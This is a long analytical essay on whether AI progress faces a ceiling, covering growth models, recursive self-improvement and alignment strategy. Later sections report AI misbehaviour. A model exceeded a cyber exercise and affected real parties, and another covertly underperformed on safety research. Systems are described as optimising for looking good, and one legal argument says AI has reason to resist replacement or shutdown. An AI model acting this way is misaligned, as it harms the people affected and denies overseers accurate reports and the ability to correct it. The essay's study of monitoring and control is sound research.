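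METR needed new tasks because models had almost exhausted the old ones. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 had just scored about 12 hours, but there were so few long tasks to test it on that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, and at the current pace horizons take over a year to grow that much. Progress could therefore have stopped for months without this measure showing it.

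Growth in time horizons has not slowed either. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested at coding and optimisation. But the current horizon of 27 hours is less than four working days, and people can complete projects that last for years. If the trend continued, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. A ceiling that prevented them from doing work that long might therefore not have had any effect yet. To test for such a ceiling, METR would have to find people willing to spend a year on each task.

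### Where an S-curve bends

Most growth that starts out exponential eventually levels off, so that the whole curve looks like an S. Ord gives the standard equation for this:

$$\text{growth} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Here $A$ is the current level, $K$ is the ceiling and $k$ is the initial growth rate. When $A$ is far below $K$, the second term is tiny, and the curve is almost identical to an exponential with no ceiling.

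Suppose METR's time horizons follow this equation and have a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the present record. The growth rate would have fallen by only a tenth so far, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4, a change far too small to detect in such noisy data. Yet the horizon would reach 90% of its ceiling in less than two years and then almost stop growing. Today's data would look practically the same if the ceiling were 270,000 hours. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI progress will probably follow an S-curve, and say that nobody knows when it will begin to slow. Ord adds that the plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

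To estimate where the scaling trend might slow, we need to know what could slow it. The most common suggestion is that models can't do much better than human work because they learn from it.

### Whether human work sets the limit

Genewein and colleagues call one version of this idea the abstraction barrier. A model that learns from human writing acquires the concepts people already have, but it might be unable to form new ones. In their thought experiment, a model has only pre-Newtonian knowledge. Its training data could include Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies, but no text explaining that the same force governs both. The model might predict the writing of its time very well and still never arrive at the idea of gravity.

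Newton also had only pre-Newtonian knowledge, so a lack of information was not the barrier. He could also check his guess against the Moon's orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 3,600 times smaller than a falling apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches its orbit. A system that could propose and test concepts in this way would not need anyone to have written about them first. The barrier is therefore most plausible for a model that only imitates text.

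A model trained to imitate people can still become somewhat better than they are. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. It did this by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest are split among several bad ones. A model that copied the players exactly would find the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chose the most common move would find it every time. This method can't correct mistakes that most players share, and a model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

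Self-play avoids this limit because the model learns from games it plays against itself. When DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero, it also trained a similar network to predict the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within a day, even though it was worse at predicting human moves.

Reinforcement learning does something similar for problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers, including reasoning that no person wrote down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

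Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that models already had from pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed hundreds of attempts. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Finding an answer after enough attempts is also a very weak form of ability, since a program that typed at random would eventually produce every proof.

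The mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026 are the strongest evidence against a cap at the human level. Nobody had previously found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or a disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, so neither was in the training data. These results rule out the claim that models can only repeat what people know. They are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier, because a new proof may combine existing concepts in a way nobody had tried.

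### The shortage of text

The limited supply of human writing may also constrain AI. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, allowing for some reuse. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion that year. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the best amount of training data grows with the square root of computing power, so fourfold annual growth in computing power doubles the text needed each year. At that rate, a developer who used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would need all 300 trillion around 2028.

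OpenAI's falling losses show no sign of a data shortage yet, although they measure only how well its models predict code. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on what they do in simulations and in the real world. This should work best where there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the last, rare cases disappear and quality declines. Later work found that keeping the original human data in the mix largely prevents this, but it only preserves quality and doesn't add new knowledge.

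### Tasks without clear answers

Both ways around the limits of human data work best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower elsewhere, but few long-running measures would show whether it was.

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, based on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to have little advantage over people at many such tasks, said he was not surprised.

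In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

These results could mean that judgment has a ceiling near or below the human level for this kind of AI, or only that models are improving at it later than at mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, which favours the second explanation. But models still do worse than people on these tasks, so nobody has yet seen whether their progress slows when they catch up.

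## Whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns

AI could keep getting more intelligent while each gain in intelligence achieved less than the one before. These diminishing returns would limit the effects of intelligence without putting a ceiling on intelligence itself. They would also slow down any AI helping to build a better AI. The evidence comes from the careers of very able people, the history of research, and the companies that now use AI to develop AI.

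### Among people

In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested the common belief that extra intelligence stops helping above some level, such as an IQ of 120. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States. People who had scored higher on ability tests when young usually did better in education and work. For most outcomes, the relationship with ability was either close to a straight line or too weak to matter, and there was no score above which more ability stopped helping.

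Studies of the general population include few people at the very top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, found such people by giving 12-year-olds a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 participants who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By the age of 38, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even among the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter later earned more patents and published more scientific work than the lowest-scoring quarter.

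In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test for military conscripts. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Very high pay may depend more on luck, family or choice of career.

We can't infer much from this about minds beyond the human range, because an IQ score measures rank. A score of 145 means about one person in 740 does as well, and a score of 300 would mean one in $10^{40}$, which is far more people than have ever lived. So a straight line between IQ and success shows how much it helps to be rarer, and we can't use it to work out how much it would help to think twice as well. Competition for jobs also turns small differences in ability into larger differences in success.

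### In science

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad notes a similar decline in medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules probably explain part of that fall.

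Whether these returns are diminishing depends on what we count. Bloom and his colleagues counted percentage growth, but we could also count the transistors added. If the number on a chip doubled every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many as one in 1971, so each doubling added about three million times as many. There were 18 times as many researchers, but that is still about 165,000 times as many new transistors per researcher. The study also measured the effect of employing more researchers, not cleverer ones. One much cleverer researcher might easily solve a problem that a thousand more people of ordinary ability can't.

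In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a little more of it helps when everything else stays the same. He described several things that limit those returns. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time. Some fields are short of data, such as particle physics, where a cleverer theorist might still have to wait for a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits also slow things down, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

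Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed they would speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That would be a very poor return on so much extra thinking, but it would still transform medicine. He expected the returns to improve over time, because an intelligent system can find ways around some obstacles, for example by designing experiments that need fewer animals or less time.

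### When AI improves AI

Falling research productivity did not end Moore's law, because chip companies kept hiring. An AI company might not need to hire, since each improvement in its AI would also give it more artificial researchers. Ord analyses this possibility with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

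Here $A$ is the AI's efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, for example by duplicating work. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about 24% if $\beta$ is 0.4, and by about 46% if it is 0.9.

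If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency $A$. Replacing $L$ with $CA$ gives

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

When computing power is fixed, the shape of growth depends on the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. Growth is exponential when the exponent is exactly 1. The table shows one case above 1 and one below, both with $\lambda$ at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a year.

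| | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Time for the second doubling | 9.7 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 42 months |
| Total time for a thousandfold improvement | Under 5 years | About 20 years |

In the first case, extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 64 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. In the second case, growth is slower than exponential but never stops, so returns can diminish forever without creating a ceiling. Ord attributes the lack of a ceiling to the simplicity of the equation, since a more flexible one can easily level off.

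Ord also points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of its AI without making them cleverer. In practice, developers would use some of that labour to make the AI more intelligent, so he regards the equation as roughly a lower bound.

### Thorstad's doubts and Davidson's estimates

Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that would need extraordinary evidence, and a few years of fast growth would not be enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the world's population. Their curve became infinite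 in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

Thorstad also asks what such growth would mean. If computer hardware doubles in capacity every two years, its capacity grows by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but it would be strange to say that AI had become 33 million times as intelligent. Supporters of the intelligence explosion have to explain what sort of intelligence could grow that much and still have the dramatic effects they predict.

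Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is less decisive, because it applies to both columns of the table and one of them still shows an explosion. He says he is describing what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI will supply. The dispute is therefore about whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and we can't settle that for AI from the history of other industries.

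In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. Growth is explosive if the ratio is above 1. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The ratios in both columns of the table, 1.75 and 0.78, fall within that range. They judged it about 60% likely that, once AI had automated AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and only 20% likely that it would produce more than ten.

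Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used more recent data to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was probably too high. But the benefit from each point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

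These estimates are too rough to show which side of the line AI is on. A small change in either exponent turns one column of the table into the other. Ord also warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

### Generation time

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped with the next. But an AI has to be built before it can help design its successor. Ord calls the time from one AI to its successor the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so AI can't become infinitely capable by any date, however large the steps are, though growth could still be faster than any exponential.

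Even small improvements can add up to infinite growth if the time between them shrinks quickly enough. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that run on the computers they are improving. They take two years to double the computers' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Within four years, they would have made infinitely many doublings.

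Real generation times probably have a minimum. Designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, and improving a model's pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes soon if the model itself stays the same. In the table's first column, efficiency doubles every three months once it has grown about a hundredfold. If training a new model still took three months, the continuous equation would become a poor guide around then. Ord thinks progress might then settle into a very fast exponential before levelling off.

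Progress could become hard to manage even without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would take a year.

### Evidence from AI companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

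In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for how often its agents succeed without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents could have improved more or less than these figures suggest.

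Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. By that estimate, having the agents is worth about as much as making the team two-thirds larger. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the larger team would work only about 1.4 times as fast.

The same researcher would give up only 30% of the team's computing power, which suggests that computing power is even harder to replace than staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. So Amodei's point about experiments applies to AI research too, and additional artificial researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

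Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. This comparison may be too harsh. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or too badly described to complete, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%.

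METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is better evidence of high returns, because it concerns finished models and not separate tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz reports that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far. Outsiders can't check METR's findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

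In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the pace of research would also double if AI gave it a single large boost and returns then diminished. To tell which is happening, METR would have to measure whether the next equally large improvement in AI speeds up research by as much again.

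### How fast and how far

The returns to AI research determine how quickly AI approaches a limit, but they don't determine how high the limit is. To show this, we can add the damping term from the S-curve equation, as Ord does:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = f(A) - \frac{f(A)^2}{K}$$

Here $f(A)$ is the rate that the earlier equation predicts, and improvement stops when $A$ reaches $K$. Suppose $K$ caps efficiency at a thousand times its starting level. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the damping slows progress by only 0.25% when efficiency has grown tenfold, 5% when it has grown a hundredfold, and about 41% when it is at half the maximum. Efficiency reaches 90% of the ceiling in about five years, compared with about 34 years when $\beta$ is 0.9. The speed of progress therefore doesn't determine how high the ceiling is, and even an explosion could end at a low one.

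Davidson and Houlden estimated that once AI could automate AI research, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. At the threefold annual improvement that Genewein and colleagues assume, that would be 13 to 34 years of progress. Some parts of the software have much less room for improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. By contrast, the computing power needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

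The brain gives a rough lower bound on how much software could improve. If it does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does about $10^{24}$ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 500 times as many operations to train. The comparison is loose, because Grok 4 stored far more facts than any person knows but was worse at many other things. Still, it suggests software could improve several hundredfold even if nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain. Davidson and Houlden's range extends much further, which would require machines to learn far more efficiently than people do.

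A high limit on efficiency would not guarantee a high limit on intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could keep accelerating while a hard ceiling limited what models can do. They also think AI could improve quickly at work that computers can check, including much of AI research, while improving slowly at the rest. A company might then have an enormous number of very cheap artificial researchers, none with better judgment than the people who built the first one.

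## Alignment priorities if AI stays near human level

If AI levels off near human level, so that machines are cheap and numerous but none is much more capable than skilled people who use AI, people could still judge most of what AI produces. Most current AI safety methods, including training on human feedback, testing and auditing, depend on this ability.

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that this will work well for much more capable systems. They cite OpenAI's example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably evaluate. If the code is no harder to follow than a good programmer's, people can evaluate it. At 300 lines an hour, ten reviewers would need about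 two months to read a million lines.

Adding reviewers corrects some mistakes, but not those that fool every reviewer in the same way, and training then strengthens whatever fooled them. This may already be a problem. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check.

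Where people can't judge an output directly, they can often compare it with what happened later. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew. People could discover that the tool didn't work by checking its warnings against patients' records, without having to be cleverer than the tool.

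Narayanan and Kapoor expect most control over AI to come from methods engineers already use for other machines. A developer can limit a program's access, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and have it shut down automatically if something goes wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that would cancel most of the benefit of automation and the person would soon approve everything without looking. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of people's jobs, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

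### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also want society's main defences to be where people use AI rather than inside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Spam filters and browser warnings protect people from fraudulent emails whoever wrote them, and better computer security would protect people from misaligned AI as well as from criminals.

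Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed that it would miss. They also think that a system that follows orders too literally would fail long before anyone gave it real power. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off.

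A system that behaved well until it had power would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect lies. This approach is much more plausible if the system is no cleverer than its examiners, so Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on the assumption that AI won't far surpass people who use AI.

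They recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society able to absorb harm from AI and recover from it. Many of the measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be. Governments could protect the free press, hire more technical experts, require AI developers to be open about their systems, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. According to the guide, resilience is also needed for diffuse harms, such as the effects of AI companions on their users, which surprised most observers.

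Other resilience measures would help only if AI stays controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition between developers, several regulators instead of one, and openly released models that anyone can run and modify. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

People who fear superintelligence often want the opposite, which is to limit who can build or own powerful AI. Governments could do this with licences, export controls or a ban on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would do harm if AI is a normal technology:

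- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits.
- If thousands of products relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
- Defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers could train their own.
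- Only employees of the few permitted companies would have the access that safety research needs.
- A liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The first objection weakens some of the others, because limits that nobody can enforce won't concentrate the industry much. But a badly enforced limit could still stop law-abiding companies without stopping criminals. The argument about single points of failure is strong if AI is a normal technology, but weaker if any developer could lose control of a superintelligence, because each additional developer would then add to the danger.

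### Law and bargaining between rough equals

Resilience limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give such an AI a reason not to cause damage. They focus mainly on AI of "moderate power", meaning roughly human level with wide margins on either side. Such a system could do serious harm but would risk losing a fight with humanity.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If it shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that can plan ahead has an equally good reason to prevent its replacement. Salib and Goldstein use invented payoffs to illustrate this conflict, and they count shutting down or retraining the AI as an attack on it.

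| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the treaty.

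Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each side gains 3 from every such exchange, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

That calculation assumes the trade will last. If the chance that relations will break down is more than 0.06% at each exchange, each side can expect to earn less than 5,000 in total. Salib and Goldstein say the exact payoffs don't matter, but trade prevents conflict only if both sides expect it to continue for a long time. Even with these rights, both sides will attack if each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AI instead, as a sacrifice that shows good faith.

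Their example of a war shows why rough equality matters. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% and people 8%. Peace would still be better for both, but people might have to accept little more than 8%. An AI that was sure to win without losses would have no reason to bargain, and Salib and Goldstein concede that people would then die whether or not AIs had rights.

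Rights could also make matters worse if an AI used its income to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. A ceiling on individual intelligence would limit this, but an AI could still buy weapons, influence or computing power for more copies. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI any right to copy or improve itself, or to keep its activities private.

Cheap copying also threatens trade between people and AI. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell even if AI is better at everything, because an AI that does minor jobs has less time for its most valuable work. But if another copy can do the minor job, nobody will pay a person more than that copy costs to run. If the cost of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that AI does for $40 today will cost about four cents in five years.

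### Dangers that a ceiling would not remove

Even an AI of ordinary ability could work far faster than its supervisors and run as millions of copies. Those copies would likely share the same flaws, whereas one human employee may break rules that others follow. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

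Testing may miss a rare flaw. If a model completes a million test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

People also can't read everything AI does, even if they could understand any part of it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to read the flagged ones.

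People need AI to check AI even when no AI is smarter than they are. But Claude may share blind spots with the copies of Claude it reviews. Redwood Research finds that using a separate copy of a model as a reviewer helps but has systematic limitations. A model can also mislead its developers without being superhuman. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

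Misuse doesn't require superintelligence, since human experts already know how to make weapons and break into networks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about biological weapons is already online, and that controls on dangerous materials work wherever the information comes from. They are right that these controls matter most, but the controls would have to stop more attempts if AI gave many more people expert help.

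A ceiling could make concentrated power more durable. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A million obedient AI workers could replace many of them, even if none was smarter than the person it replaced. Aligning AI with its owner's wishes would make this problem worse. If large groups of such systems could outperform whole research fields, AI would still surpass people despite a ceiling on each system.

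### Safety that depends on limited ability

AI companies already rely partly on their models' limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger of misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities that testers have not discovered). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had rated the risk from misalignment "very low". The new report raised the rating to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

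Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

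An argument from limited ability is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. It gives no reason to think the model wouldn't try, so it no longer holds once a model could succeed. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review came out on 20 October. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, the longest time horizon would have grown by about 85% between those dates. This growth shows how quickly evidence about a model's limits can go out of date, although time horizons don't measure danger. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its argument.

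It is also getting harder to tell when the argument no longer holds. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, so they can no longer measure how much a model has improved. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

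If AI stopped improving soon, the argument might hold indefinitely, but the ceiling would have to be below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Human level may not be low enough, because millions of copies of a system no cleverer than a good human hacker could do enormous damage.

### Weighing the two errors

Governments and AI companies must choose their policies before anyone knows whether there is a ceiling. They might prepare for a superintelligence that never comes, or be unprepared if it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to choose between policies by multiplying the probability of each mistake by how bad it would be, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probabilities. A rough calculation can still show what the disagreement depends on.

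Suppose superintelligence would cause an unprepared world losses 100 times the cost of preparing, and preparing would prevent a tenth of those losses. Preparing is then worth the cost if the chance of superintelligence is above 10%. If it would prevent only 2% of the losses, the chance has to be above 50%. If it would increase the losses, no probability justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to AI might make catastrophes more likely, so someone could expect superintelligence within a few years and still agree with them in opposing licences.

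It also matters which mistakes people can undo. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, though the companies that profit from it will try to stop this. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and if people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never regain it. This is a reason to be especially careful about releasing the most capable models openly, even for someone who thinks AI will probably be a normal technology. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

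They want policymakers to be ready to change course, which requires timely warning. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into a system that detects when agents become able to transform particular fields. Cotra (2026) is less optimistic about measuring the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. New laws often take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. But without such evidence, it will struggle to justify severe restrictions to people who doubt the danger.

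Cotra wants companies to make their evidence about risk public. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency, and they have been working with the *AI 2027* team, which forecast imminent superintelligence, on a statement of shared views. They also consider research funding an area where the two sides can compromise. Research on how to supervise systems more capable than people takes money and researchers' time but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. Much of that work will be unnecessary if AI stays near human level, but if it doesn't, a few months' warning would probably be too short to start from nothing.

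## Alignment priorities if AI can go far beyond human level

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. Shah and colleagues point out that AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, and that AI systems are becoming more general. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best people, and found none. They admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". Chollet has since offered a reason why progress might stop there, arguing that people are close to the best possible learners.

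The assumption mainly affects how the plan handles supervision. People can't reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues want AI to help people supervise AI. They expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety. Other parts of the plan would make sense even with a ceiling near human level. For example, the plan has developers limit what a model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be disloyal.

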